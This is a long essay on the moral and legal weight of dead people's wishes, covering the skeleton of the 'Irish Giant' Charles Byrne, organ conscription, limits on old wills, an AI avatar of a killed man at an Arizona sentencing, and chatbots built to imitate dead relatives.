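Like Ruth's wish that her brother take Sam in, wishes about one's own corpse apply only after death. Charles Byrne had a very definite wish about his. He came from a hamlet in the north of Ireland. A tumour of the pituitary gland, which releases growth hormone, made him 7 feet 7 inches tall. He began exhibiting himself for money as a teenager, and by 1782 he was a London celebrity known as the Irish Giant. In April 1783 a thief took £700 from him in a pub, most of what he had earned. He died two months later, aged 22.

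In his last weeks Byrne was terrified that the surgeon John Hunter would get his body. Hunter had a private anatomical museum and bought corpses from grave robbers. Byrne asked his friends to seal him in a lead coffin and bury him at sea. Smithsonian magazine's *Why a London Museum Is Removing the Skeleton of an 'Irish Giant'* quotes a newspaper report that surgeons "surrounded his house just as Greenland harpooners would an enormous whale". Hunter reportedly paid someone £500 to replace the body with something heavy, and Byrne's friends dropped the coffin into the sea at Margate. Hunter boiled the corpse down to its bones, hid them, and put the skeleton on show a few years later.

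The British government bought Hunter's collection after his death and gave it to the body that became the Royal College of Surgeons of England. Its Hunterian Museum displayed Byrne's skeleton for about two hundred years. On 11 January 2023 the trustees announced that the skeleton would not be on show when the museum reopened. The College's *Statement on the skeleton of Charles Byrne* (2023) adds that the trustees are keeping it for research into gigantism and acromegaly, the conditions his tumour caused. Dawn Kemp, a director at the College, said that "what Hunter did was wrong" and described taking the skeleton off display as a first step, according to Artdaily's *London Museum removes 'Irish Giant' skeleton from display*.

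### Burial or the museum store

The debate before this decision took place largely in the British Medical Journal. Doyal and Muinzer (2011), in *Should the skeleton of "the Irish giant" be buried at sea?*, accepted that the skeleton had been useful to medicine. In 1909 the surgeon Harvey Cushing had the skull opened and saw that the hollow for the pituitary gland was greatly enlarged, which linked gigantism to tumours of the gland. But Cushing did not need the bones to be on public display. Doyal and Muinzer added that scientists now had Byrne's DNA, that living patients could volunteer for research, and that a model skeleton could teach the public just as well.

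Chahal and colleagues (2011), in *AIP Mutation in Pituitary Adenomas in the 18th Century and Today*, found a mutation in DNA from two of Byrne's teeth. Four present-day families in Northern Ireland carried the same mutation. Radian, Diekmann and colleagues (2016), in *Increased Population Risk of AIP-Related Acromegaly and Gigantism in Ireland*, looked for it in the general population and found 6 carriers among 936 volunteers from Mid Ulster, the area Byrne came from, 1 among 1,000 from Greater Belfast and none among 2,094 from the Republic of Ireland. They estimated that about 432 people alive today carry it, with a very wide margin of error. If a fifth of carriers develop a tumour, about 86 people would benefit from early diagnosis.

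These findings are a strong reason to be glad that the skeleton survived until 2011, but a weaker reason to keep it now, since the screening in Mid Ulster used saliva from living people. The trustees reply that nobody can foresee what new techniques might reveal, and nobody in 1909 could have foreseen extracting DNA from a tooth. Doyal and Muinzer (2012) answer in *Bury the 'Irish Giant'* that the same could be said of anyone's skeleton, so it would be a reason to collect them all. But Byrne's skeleton has more research value than most, because doctors now treat these tumours and few skeletons show what happens when they don't. Even so, as Doyal and Muinzer observed, its rarity is a reason only to store it, not to exhibit it.

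Sam Alberti, then the College's director of museums, argued for keeping Byrne on display in *The contributions made by human remains* (Alberti, 2012). He wrote that there was no direct evidence of what Byrne wanted, although Byrne was unlikely to have chosen dissection. He also reported that people with the same condition, who shared an ancestor with Byrne, had asked the museum to leave the skeleton where it was. Doyal and Muinzer (2012) replied in *The Hunterian Museum will continue to display Byrne's skeleton* that this ancestor may have lived thousands of years ago, which hardly makes these people Byrne's family. A later estimate was that the ancestor lived about 2,550 years ago. Doyal and Muinzer knew of only one such person who had expressed this view publicly, Brendan Holland, and Muinzer (2018) questions whether he is independent of the museum, which used extracts from a talk he gave.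 Holland's view still deserves a hearing as that of a patient who benefits from the research, not as that of a relative.

Other critics warned that burying Byrne would commit museums to burying every specimen acquired before anatomists began asking for consent. Doyal and Muinzer reply that most such specimens are anonymous or came from donors, while we know what Byrne wanted. This limits the consequences for museums, but it gives a celebrity more protection than people whose wishes nobody wrote down. The Hunterian also displays the dissected remains of Italian criminals executed in the seventeenth century, who probably did not want to be displayed either.

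The journal polled its readers online. In the last count that Doyal and Muinzer (2012) saw, 310 voted for burial at sea, 176 for leaving the skeleton on display and 74 for taking it off display but keeping it for research. The trustees eventually chose the last of these, which had the fewest votes. Readers chose whether to vote, so the poll is not good evidence of what doctors in general thought.

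We also don't know how much burial at sea mattered to Byrne. *A grave situation* (Muinzer 2013) reports a folk tradition, found during fieldwork near Byrne's home, that he wanted above all to be buried at a local site. If the tradition is right, he may have asked for burial at sea only because Hunter's men could dig up a grave. That would be a reason to ask people in Mid Ulster where his remains should go, but it wouldn't support keeping them in a London storeroom.

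### If nobody would mind

Byrne has no known relatives, and his friends died long ago. Suppose the public also lost interest, so that nobody would be upset whatever the trustees did with his skeleton. Only some of the reasons philosophers have offered for honouring the wishes of the dead would still apply.

**Byrne's interests.** If what happens after death can harm the person who was once alive, as Pitcher and Feinberg thought, the trustees have a reason to bury Byrne that doesn't depend on anyone's feelings now. He badly wanted to stay out of Hunter's museum, and every year his skeleton remains in the collection frustrates that desire further, or at least continues to frustrate it. But if the importance of a desire depends on how long the person had it, Byrne's few weeks of terror count for very little, which is as hard to accept as it was in Ruth's case.

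His reasons also matter. Doyal and Muinzer suggest that religious beliefs may have added to his fear. If he wanted an intact body only because he thought he would need it in an afterlife, and there is no afterlife, a theorist who counts only well-informed desires could ignore that wish. But Byrne could have hated the thought of strangers staring at his bones even if he didn't believe he would be aware of it.

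If Byrne has a right to burial, the trustees' duty to bury him is owed to him. By contrast, if a friend had promised Byrne's mother to see him buried, the friend would have owed that duty to her, even though it concerned Byrne. The difference matters, as Bowen (2022) explains in *The Interest Theory of Rights at the Margins*, because someone who breaks a duty owed to a dead person wrongs that person, and the living can resent it on the dead person's behalf.

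Whether the dead can hold rights depends on what rights are. On the will theory, a person holds a right only if they have some control over another person's duty, such as the power to waive it. The dead can't waive anything, so the theory has trouble counting them as right-holders, as it does with small children. On the interest theory, rights protect interests. Bowen, who had argued against posthumous harm at a seminar in 2015, now thinks that the dead have interests for much the same reason as the living, and so can hold rights.

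The interest theory has two versions. On one, Byrne has a right only if his interest is weighty enough to put the trustees under a duty, so a small interest might not outweigh the research. On the other, he has a right if the trustees' duty serves his interest, even if his interest is not the reason for the duty. For instance, he would still hold the right if the trustees had to bury him because of public policy. On both versions, he can have the right even if nobody is upset. But both require that he has an interest in what happens now, so neither helps anyone who doubts that he does.

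**The benefit to the living.** Most of us have wishes about our bodies, and Muinzer (2014), in *Bones of Contention*, points out that we must rely on others to respect those wishes. If museums and hospitals ignored them, we would have reason to worry while alive. A hedonist can accept this, because worry is a feeling.

But this reason disappears if nobody finds out. Hunter kept Byrne's bones hidden for years, while Byrne's friends believed they had carried out his request. If the only reason to honour a dead man's wishes is that the living would otherwise worry, it is hard to say what was wrong with boiling the body in secret, apart from the risk of discovery. A defender can reply that we are all better off if everyone follows a rule against such things, even when nobody would find out. That is probably true, but it seems to explain why the rule is useful rather than what was wrong with Hunter's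 treatment of Byrne.

The lawyer and philosopher Charles Foster imagines a patient who leaves his body to medical students, one of whom cuts off an ear and takes it home to use as an ashtray. *How to conceive the dignity of the dead?* (Münch, Müller-Salo and Schwarz, 2023) adds that the patient lived such a lonely life that nobody mourns him. Most people still think the student did something wrong. But the patient consented to dissection and may never have thought about his ears, so it is not obvious that the student frustrated any of his desires. Münch and colleagues think that claims about the interests of the dead, or about a dignity that remains in the corpse, rest on disputed metaphysics. They propose instead that people who handle a corpse should take an appropriate attitude towards it, whether or not anyone is watching.

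This explains the ashtray better than the other accounts do. It gives less guidance about Byrne, because Alberti could say that the museum's display, which he called "a calm and dignified exhibition", already treated Byrne respectfully. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham asked for his body to go on display, and University College London has shown it for well over a century. This doesn't seem to insult him, while putting Byrne in a similar cabinet does seem insulting, and the obvious difference is that Bentham asked for it. So respect for the dead has to include respect for what they wanted. Someone who holds this view can deny that burying Byrne would make his life go better, but then has to explain why his wishes matter.

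### What the law enforces

Under English law, executors must distribute property as the will directs, but burial instructions in the same will have only moral force. Courts hold that nobody can own a corpse, so nobody can leave one to anyone. After Henry Crookenden's family buried him, his friend Eliza Williams had him cremated, as he had instructed in writing. In 1882 a court refused to make his executors repay her.

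The rule that nobody owns a corpse also meant that Hunter could not steal Byrne's body. Muinzer thinks Hunter probably broke the law in other ways, by interfering with others' duty to bury Byrne and by preventing a lawful burial. That duty usually falls on the closest relatives, and a relative of Byrne's who came forward today might have a credible claim to the skeleton. Lowth (2021) goes further in *Charles Byrne, Last Victim of the Bodysnatchers*, arguing that the common law gives Byrne himself the right to be buried and to direct the disposal of his body. This conflicts with the usual view that such directions are not legally binding.

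The law protects a refusal much better than a request. Under the Human Tissue Act 2004, researchers may not use the body of someone who competently refused before dying. Hunter could not lawfully do today what he did in 1783, although Byrne's friends would still have no legal duty to bury him at sea. The Act does not apply to Byrne, because he died too long ago.

| What the person decided while alive | Does it bind others in England? | Who can depart from it? |
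|---|---|---|
| Who inherits their property | Yes | A court, for example to provide for a neglected dependant |
| Burial, cremation or a place of burial | No | Whoever is responsible for the funeral |
| Refusal of research or organ donation | Yes | Nobody, though a coroner can still order a post-mortem |
| Agreement to organ donation | It permits donation but doesn't compel it | In practice, the family |

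Since 2020, English law has presumed that most adults agree to donate their organs unless they have said otherwise. Nurses still talk to the family, and surgeons do not normally go ahead if relatives object. In Norway, relatives cannot veto a donation to which the dead person agreed, but they can if the person left no view. If the person left no known view and doctors cannot find any relatives, the doctors may not take the organs. Hol (2025), in *Ethics and metaphysics of cadaveric organ conscription for transplantation*, reports that this is because a family might turn up later and be distressed. The rule therefore prevents donation even when the person has no surviving family.

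### Taking organs without asking

Hol thinks that hospitals should take usable organs from everyone who dies, whatever the person or the family wanted. No country does this. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People die waiting for organs, and any system that relies on consent leads families to bury or burn organs that could have saved them.
2. A corpse is a mere thing, so it has no interests or rights, and taking its organs costs the dead nothing.
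3. The family's distress is real but matters less than a patient's life.
4. So hospitals should take the organs.

He adds that this would be fairer, because at present people can refuse to donate and still receive a transplant. States already order post-mortems after suspicious deaths without asking anyone's permission. John Harris, who has argued for similar policies since the 1980s, described philosophers' attention to the interests of the dead as "self-indulgent nonsense at best".

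The second step is the weak one. Pitcher's claim was about the person who was once alive, and that person could have wishes about a thing, so nobody in this debate needs to claim that a corpse has interests. A house is also a mere thing, but we do not conclude that we can ignore its late owner's will. Hol compares organs to an old coat that someone gives away for another person to wear, but the coat's owner chose to give it away. His conclusion therefore depends on the Epicurean claim, which he accepts, that nothing after death matters to the person who died, and not on what kind of object a corpse is.

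Someone who rejects that claim can still agree with Hol. Even if taking a dead man's kidney against his wishes harms him, letting a living patient die harms the patient much more. The best objection concerns people who are still alive. McGuinness and Brazier, whose argument Doyal and Muinzer summarise, think that knowing doctors will use their bodies against their will could seriously harm people, particularly those who believe it will affect their afterlife. There is little direct evidence of how bad this would be, since no country conscripts organs.

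Byrne's case is easier than organ donation because nobody is known to need his bones. Doyal and Muinzer suspect that both sides of the organ debate would agree to honour a dead person's wishes when ignoring them would not save a life.

### How long a wish should last

Even wills do not bind for ever. In 1882 an English court refused to enforce an instruction in a will to block up most of a house for twenty years, which would have benefited nobody. The best-known limit is the rule against perpetuities, which stops people from controlling who owns property in the distant future. Under the traditional rule, a gift is valid only if it is certain to take effect, if at all, within 21 years of the death of somebody who was alive when the gift was made.

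Suppose Ann's will had left a field to the first of her descendants to qualify as a vet. Everyone alive at Ann's death might die, and a descendant might qualify a hundred years later. Under the traditional rule against perpetuities, that possibility makes the gift fail from the start, even if her granddaughter is already at veterinary college. England and Wales now allow 125 years for most new trusts and wait to see whether the gift takes effect in that time, and some American states have abolished the rule for many trusts. Charities are largely exempt, so Ann could have had one look after her reserve indefinitely, but if the charity's purpose became useless, the authorities could approve a different one.

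Lawyers usually defend such limits as protecting the living. If every owner could restrict the use of their land forever, later generations would have less and less land they could use as they saw fit. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living. Some countries apply similar thinking to bodies. In Germany, families commonly lease a grave for a few decades, after which the cemetery can reuse the plot.

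None of this shows that a wish matters less merely because it is old, just as the date of the draining did not change the size of Ann's loss. The better reasons to give old wishes less weight are that we become less sure what the person wanted, circumstances change in ways they never considered, and the burden on the living grows. Relatives and friends who would be hurt also die, which matters if we honour such wishes for the sake of the living.

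Museums have recently been giving weight to the wishes of people who died long ago. In September 2026 Manchester Museum took an ancient Egyptian woman called Asru off display. The Museums Association's *Two significant developments in the care of human remains in UK collections* (2026) reports that the museum cited its understanding of her wishes, since Egyptians of her rank expected to stay wrapped and out of sight in their coffins. Glasgow's museums have gone further with a draft policy, described in NDTV's *Museum Faces Backlash For Removing Ancient Mummies Over 'Lack Of Consent'*, of displaying human remains only with documented consent from the dead person or, in some cases, their descendants. One critic objected that nobody can ask permission from people who died thousands of years ago.

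The objection is fair against a policy that requires documents, because almost no ancient person could meet that requirement, including any who would have been delighted to be seen. It does not apply to Manchester's reasoning, which relies on evidence of what Asru probably wanted. That evidence is about her class rather than her personally, so it is weaker than the evidence about Byrne. It also does not show that she would have preferred a museum store to a gallery, and the museum says the store is not meant to be her permanent resting place.

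Other returns depend more on communities than on the wishes of the individual dead. In December 2026 Trinity College Dublin agreed to return ten skulls that its researchers had taken from west Kerry in the nineteenth century. According to The Irish Times' *Trinity College Dublin to return human skulls taken from west Kerry* (2026), tests on the wider collection dated the deaths to between 607 and 1890. Nobody knows what most of these people wanted, but a local group had asked for the skulls back, and the college did not treat the oldest remains as having a weaker claim to be returned.

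The usual reasons for letting a wish lapse are especially weak in Byrne's case. We know roughly what he wanted. Medicine has changed since 1783, but he had already refused the use that Hunter made of him. Burying him would tie up no land or money and would happen only once. The living would lose the chance of future discoveries from his bones, which might be worth something, but nobody has yet named a particular study that needs them.

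The trustees also cite the terms on which the government handed over the collection in 1799, which require them to keep it "in as perfect a state as possible". Those terms are nearly as old as Byrne's request, but the government, unlike Byrne, can still change its mind about what it asked for.

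## An AI avatar of a killed man addresses an Arizona court

Charles Byrne told his friends what he wanted done with his body, but most people leave no instructions about the questions that come up after they die, and their families have to guess. On 13 November 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old military veteran, at a red light in Chandler, Arizona. Pelkey had got out of his truck and walked towards Horcasitas's car. At the sentencing on 1 May 2025, Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of him addressed Horcasitas and the judge.

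### Who wrote the words

Arizona allows a dead victim's family to address the judge in any digital format before sentencing. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had been trying to write her statement for two years. According to NBC Los Angeles' *Road rage victim 'speaks' via AI at his killer's sentencing*, she did not think of having her brother speak until a week and a half before the trial. Horcasitas was being tried a second time because prosecutors had withheld evidence before the first trial.

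Wales wrote the script. ABC News' *AI-generated video gave victim a voice at his killer's sentencing in Arizona* reports that her husband and a friend, who had made lifelike avatars before, copied Pelkey's voice and speech patterns from a video clip. They made the face from a single photograph, edited to remove his glasses and a logo on his hat and to trim his beard. The finished video also included real footage of him.

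The video opened with a disclosure that the speaker was a version of Pelkey recreated through AI. Wales then had the avatar tell Horcasitas that they could probably have been friends in another life, and say "I believe in forgiveness". Another of her lines called the video "a true representation" of who Pelkey was.

The judge, Todd Lang, said, "I loved that AI." He added that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness of Mr. Horcasitas" seemed genuine and that he hadn't heard Pelkey ask for the maximum sentence. The defence had asked for seven years and the prosecution for nine. Lang imposed the maximum, ten and a half years.

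*'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O'Grady, 2026) covers a Harvard event in October 2026 at which Wales described how she had written the script. She left out anything she wasn't sure her brother would say. She didn't know whether Pelkey would have forgiven Horcasitas or asked for a particular sentence, so she had the avatar do neither, though she herself wanted the maximum sentence.

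The judge thought the avatar had forgiven the killer, though the scriptwriter had deliberately left that out. The mistake was easy to make, since most people who heard a dead man tell his killer that he believed in forgiveness would think he was offering it. The judge also treated the avatar's silence about the sentence as a fact about Pelkey, when it reflected only Pelkey's sister's uncertainty.

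### The appeal

Horcasitas's lawyer did not object at the hearing, so the appeal could succeed only if the judges found a fundamental error. On 30 September 2026, three judges of the Arizona Court of Appeals found such an error and threw out the sentence, but upheld the conviction. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes their opinion at length.

The state had argued that the video was reliable because Wales and Pelkey were close, the script matched what she thought he would say, and it was consistent with a statement of his own, which his brother read out in court. The judges answered that the video came from his sister's imagination. They wrote that it "erases the interpretive distance" between what a family believes the victim would have said and the victim's own voice, and that no disclaimer could fix this. They did not object to the real footage.

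Oddly, the conciliatory script harmed the defendant. Horcasitas's lawyer on appeal, Kristen Reller, argued that the lifelike recreation carried too much emotional weight. Seeing a likeable, forgiving man on a screen might well make his death seem worse, whatever he appears to say about punishment. The appeal judges admitted that they could not tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but had no doubt that it had. Wales told KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026) that the emotion was the point, because the family had one day to humanise the victim. By the end of October 2026, prosecutors were appealing to the Arizona Supreme Court.

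### Three different wishes

An avatar like Pelkey's might express something he wanted, something he would have wanted, or something his family wants.

| Wish | Possible example in this case | Who had it? | How could anyone find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Pelkey wanted | That people forgive one another | Pelkey, while he was alive | From what he wrote, said and did |
| What he would have wanted | A shorter or longer sentence for Horcasitas | Perhaps nobody | Only by inference from his character |
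| What his family wants | The maximum sentence | Wales and other relatives | By asking them |

Only the first is plainly a desire of Pelkey's. The family's wish is just as real, but it belongs to living people, who learned it had been satisfied when Lang announced the sentence. Even if the sentence was good for them, that does not mean it was good for Pelkey.

Pelkey may never have had any wish about Horcasitas's sentence, because he died before there was a case. He could have had a more general wish that covered it. If he had told his friends, "If anyone ever kills me, don't ask for revenge," he would have expressed a conditional desire, like Ruth's wish that her brother take Sam in if she died. Being killed would have met the condition, and the sentence could then have satisfied or frustrated his desire. A belief in forgiveness is less specific, since many people who forgive those who wrong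 them still think courts should punish the offenders.

### What "he would have wanted it" can mean

Sometimes the phrase describes a desire the person really had. People want many things they are not thinking about, and Ruth still wanted Sam to thrive while she was asleep. If we say she would have wanted someone to comfort him at her funeral, we are probably describing something she wanted all along, even if she never put it into words.

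The phrase can also refer to a means to something the person wanted. Suppose Sam needs an operation at twenty for an illness Ruth had never heard of. She had no desire about the operation, but she wanted him to thrive, and the operation helps satisfy that desire. A desire theorist who counts events after death can say that the operation benefits her.

In other cases, the person would have had to make up their mind. Pelkey would have had to think about how to choose a prison sentence between seven years and ten and a half, and his answer might have surprised everyone. If he had no wish about it, then under a theory that counts only the desires people actually have, the sentence was neither good nor bad for him. Counting desires that people never had would have strange results, because everyone who ever lived could gain or lose from events they had never imagined, as long as they would have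 cared if told.

Some desire theorists count what people would want if they were well informed, so they could count Pelkey's hypothetical wish. But they would have to specify the circumstances in which a well-informed Pelkey forms it. If he had survived the shooting and sat through two trials, he might have become as angry as his sister. If someone had asked him in the abstract the day before the shooting, he might have been merciful. Both answers would be his, and it is hard to see why one should count more than the other.

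Doctors face a milder version of this problem when a patient can no longer make decisions. In many countries relatives must decide as the patient would have decided, a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question, what the patient would choose in the current circumstances if able to, and a moral claim, that we should act on the answer. We can imagine a patient with dementia thinking clearly for five minutes about the treatment in front of her. There is no obvious way to imagine Pelkey considering his current circumstances, because they included his own death.

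Supporters usually defend substituted judgment as a way of respecting the choices people made when they could still choose, whether or not it benefits the patient. That reason might also apply to the dead, but it is weaker when the person never made a relevant choice.

### How well relatives predict

Law professor Gary Marchant told NBC Los Angeles that Pelkey's family "would have the best sense of what he would have said", though he also called the video "completely fake". Medical researchers have tested how well relatives do at a simpler task. They ask a patient, for example, whether they would want resuscitation if they were in a coma, and separately ask the person who would decide for them, usually a relative, to predict the answer.

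Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise a 2006 review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of people and 151 scenarios. The predictions were right about 68% of the time. People the patients had chosen themselves did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's preferences beforehand did not help. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that accuracy in the same review was 79% for scenarios about the patient's current health but only 58% for those about dementia, which the patients had never had. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gives a median accuracy of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. It includes a 1994 study in which relatives who had discussed the patient's preferences did predict better, so the evidence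 on discussion is mixed.

Even 68% may flatter the relatives, because some questions are easy. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, researchers asked 200 pairs whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. The relatives were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always answered yes would have been right 97.5% of the time. Statisticians allow for this with a measure called kappa, which compares the agreement observed with the agreement expected by chance. Here 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of relatives said yes, so chance alone would produce agreement in 0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 95.1% of pairs:

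kappa = (0.960 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In another scenario in the study, kappa was slightly below zero.

Shalowitz and colleagues also found that relatives predicted patients' wishes no more accurately than a simple rule based on surveys of the American public. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. It was right 78.5% of the time, and the relatives were right 78.4% of the time in the same scenarios.

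Wales had an easier task in one way, since she could leave out whatever she wasn't sure of, while the relatives in these studies had to answer every question. Each added claim is another chance of error. If a script makes five independent claims, each with a 68% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.68⁵, or about 15%. But nobody can check her script as researchers checked the relatives' answers, because nobody can ask Pelkey.

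The 68% figure is useful to a desire theorist only if the person had a wish to predict. Suppose a dead man had a wish of strength 5 about some yes-or-no question, and his sister has a 68% chance of guessing it. If events after death count, acting on her guess is worth 0.68 × 5 − 0.32 × 5 = 1.8 to him on average, compared with 5 if he had written the wish down. If he had no wish, acting on her guess is worth nothing to him, however well she knew him.

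### Language models trained on one person

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed surveying many people about treatment and using the results to predict, from traits such as age, religion and education, what an incapacitated patient would choose. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea back to 2007. The newer proposal is a *personalised* patient preference predictor, a language model trained on one patient's writings and other records. Its supporters still discuss it as something researchers have yet to build.

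The closest test, reported in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, used a different method. Researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a sample of each person's choices between hypothetical treatments and had it predict that person's other choices. GPT-4 was right 70.5% of the time. In a further experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off.

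The researchers describe this as comparable to the accuracy of relatives, but the tasks were different because GPT-4 had the person's answers to very similar questions, which relatives usually don't have. The test also doesn't show that a model could work out someone's wishes from years of emails. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may do better.

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that doctors and relatives do not need a personalised predictor when a patient's messages contain evidence of what the patient wanted, because they can read the messages, with more context than a model's answer preserves. If the messages contain no such evidence, the model will still produce a plausible answer, but at best it will reflect what similar people want.

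The dilemma fits Pelkey's case well. His family could play real footage of him and read out what he had written, and the appeal judges objected to neither. Nobody seems to have had any evidence from him about the sentence, so even a model trained on everything he ever wrote would have had to guess. But the dilemma is less convincing when the evidence consists of small hints scattered across thousands of messages. No relative at a hospital bedside has time to read them all, and a model that showed the family the relevant passages would be useful because they could then judge the evidence themselves.

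Many relatives apparently believe that their authority to decide for a patient doesn't depend on correctly predicting what the patient would want. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 people who had made decisions for incapacitated patients. Twenty-one supported using predictors, but a major theme was that the relatives, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. The other five would not use a predictor because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

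### When the words would be his

An avatar's words would be Pelkey's own if he had written them for that purpose. If it read out his statement word for word, it would be doing much what his brother did in court. But the people who made it would still choose its tone of voice and facial expression, and either could change how a judge understood the words, for example by making a sentence about forgiveness seem warm or weary.

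Ordinary messages and posts are weaker evidence, because people write them for other readers and about other things. The most convincing record would be about the question at hand and give a view that the person had thought about and never taken back. Unlike a victim who lived for some weeks after an attack, Pelkey could not leave such a record.

He could, however, have authorized someone to speak for him. If he had signed a document asking Wales to speak for him in court after his death, he would have had an actual desire that she do so, and she would have satisfied it by speaking. Her words would then have counted as spoken on his behalf, much as a lawyer's words count as spoken on behalf of a client. That would not make them a report of what he thought, since a lawyer can represent a client while saying things that surprise him.

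Accuracy would not give a model the authority to speak for a dead person. A model that predicted people's wishes correctly 95% of the time would be much better evidence than a relative's guess, but its output would still be a forecast, and the honest way to present it would be "he would probably have said this". Wales now expects to read the same words herself if there is a new sentencing. The judge would then hear what a sister believes about her brother, and could consider how well she knew him. The family would lose the effect of his face and voice, but the appeal judges thought that effect was unfair to Horcasitas.

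The judges objected to words that Wales had imagined. Their reasoning would be much weaker against an avatar reading a statement the victim had signed, although Reller's complaint about its emotional weight would still apply.

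## Chatbots of dead relatives and the data people leave behind

A griefbot, also called a deadbot, is an AI system designed to talk like a particular dead person. It is built from the person's digital remains, meaning the messages, recordings, images and accounts they left behind. Stacey Wales wrote every word that her brother's avatar spoke in court, but mourners who want a conversation usually rely on a language model to generate the words.

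### Replaying the dead and writing for them

Kozlovski, Harbinja and Dobbe (2026), in *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots*, describe products that work in very different ways. HereAfter AI records people telling stories about their lives. Relatives can later ask questions, and the software answers with material from those recordings. It may choose an unsuitable story, but the person did tell it. Other products use a language model to write new sentences in the dead person's style. Making one goes roughly like this:

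1. Someone collects the person's messages, emails or recordings, or just writes a description of them.
2. They give this to a general language model, which can already write fluent text. They can put it in the model's instructions, train the model further on it, or let the model look up passages as it answers.
3. The model replies to whatever the mourner types, though filters may block some topics.
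4. Some makers add a copy of the person's voice or a moving image of their face.

A model that looks up passages can cite an old letter that supports its answer. Kozlovski and colleagues point out that the mourner still cannot know whether the dead person would have said it.

Chatbots of dead people are often made by someone mourning them. In 2016 Eugenia Kuyda made one from the text messages of her friend Roman Mazurenko, who had died in an accident. Joshua Barbeau used a website called Project December to simulate his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, eight years after she died, supplying old texts, Facebook messages and a short description. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) reports that OpenAI then temporarily cut the website off from its GPT-3 model, citing concerns about bots that mimic real people without their consent.

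Some people help prepare their own chatbots before they die. When John Vlahos learned that he was dying, his son James recorded about a dozen hour-long interviews with him and built a "Dadbot" from his father's stories, jokes and songs. Michael Bommer, who had terminal cancer, recorded 300 phrases so that a company called Eternos could copy his voice. Unlike the Dadbot, which was mostly limited to what John Vlahos had said, Bommer's system can answer questions that he never heard.

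Strangers can also recreate the dead. In 2024 someone posted an AI video of the dead Chinese singer Qiao Renliang greeting his fans. His father said that nobody had consulted the family and that he wanted the video taken down.

*Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined the public web pages of 93 services, of which 17 were for dead pets and 23 were general tools for copying a voice, face or personality. Only 14 prominently featured people recording themselves before death, while 53 took the uploader's word that they were entitled to make the copy. One researcher did most of the classification, and a company may run checks that its website doesn't mention, though a relative who wanted to object would have only the website to go on.

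### What mourners report

In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 people aged 22 to 50 who had lost a relative or friend. Each participant chatted over Zoom with two bots of that person, in random order, for about 20 minutes each. One bot wrote as the dead person ("I love tulips") and the other wrote about them ("Jenny's favorite flower was the tulip"). A researcher pasted each message into GPT-4, checked the reply and sent it back, which took a minute or more each time.

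Most participants found the first-person bot more vivid, but many addressed the third-person bot as "grandma" or "grandpa" even after it had introduced itself as speaking about her or him. Participants forgave factual mistakes much more readily than mistakes of tone. One man gave up on the bot of his stepfather after it used a greeting his stepfather would never have used. One woman thought the third-person bot was more like her grandmother, who talked at her and never had a conversation with her.

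All 16 people who tried a chatbot of a dead loved one said they would use one again, according to Denver7's *Would you talk to a deceased loved one using AI?*. But many of those who praised it said they would not recommend it to others, and some said a brother or father should never use it. They may have been right about their relatives, or they may have found it easier to see the danger to someone else than to themselves.

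The study provides little evidence about acute grief or long-term use. Each participant tried the bots once, only two had lost the person within the past year, and ten had chosen a grandparent. The researchers wrote the bots' instructions from the participants' descriptions and used none of the dead person's own data, so a reply that felt right matched the participant's idea of that person.

For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had used a deadbot for between one month and two years. Seventeen had used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, so a mourner doesn't need a specialist company. Participants chose carefully what to tell their bots, and one woman kept back anything shameful about her grandmother. Another corrected the bot of her father with "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." A man attributed the memory lapses of his uncle's bot to his uncle's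 age.

The bots also changed what some people remembered. One woman showed an old photo to the bot of her grandmother, which replied with a detailed story about a windy day when the woman had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. She couldn't tell whether she had forgotten this or the bot had invented it. The daughter who corrected her bot said she was gradually forgetting how stern her father had been, because she didn't want him to be like that. Most of the 26 said the bots had comforted them, but Li and Lan recruited them on social media, where people who had hated the experience may be less likely to discuss it.

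It is unclear how many bereaved people use griefbots. Empathy's *Grief in the Age of AI*, a company survey of more than 6,000 bereaved adults, reports that nearly one in four AI users had turned to AI during bereavement. That figure covers any use, including practical guidance. While 56% of respondents were comfortable with AI doing tasks such as paperwork, only 23% were comfortable with AI recreating a loved one's voice. *AI ghosts are a ‘tool of our age.’* (Beauchemin, 2026) reports a Canadian survey in which most people said they would not use a griefbot after losing a partner.

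These studies measure how the living feel. One woman in the Colorado study remembered her grandmother promising, years earlier, to visit her after death. She felt that the bot had kept the promise, thanked it, and asked it to come again. But her grandmother presumably wanted to make the visit herself, and a researcher pasting replies from GPT-4 did not satisfy that wish, however comforting the conversation was.

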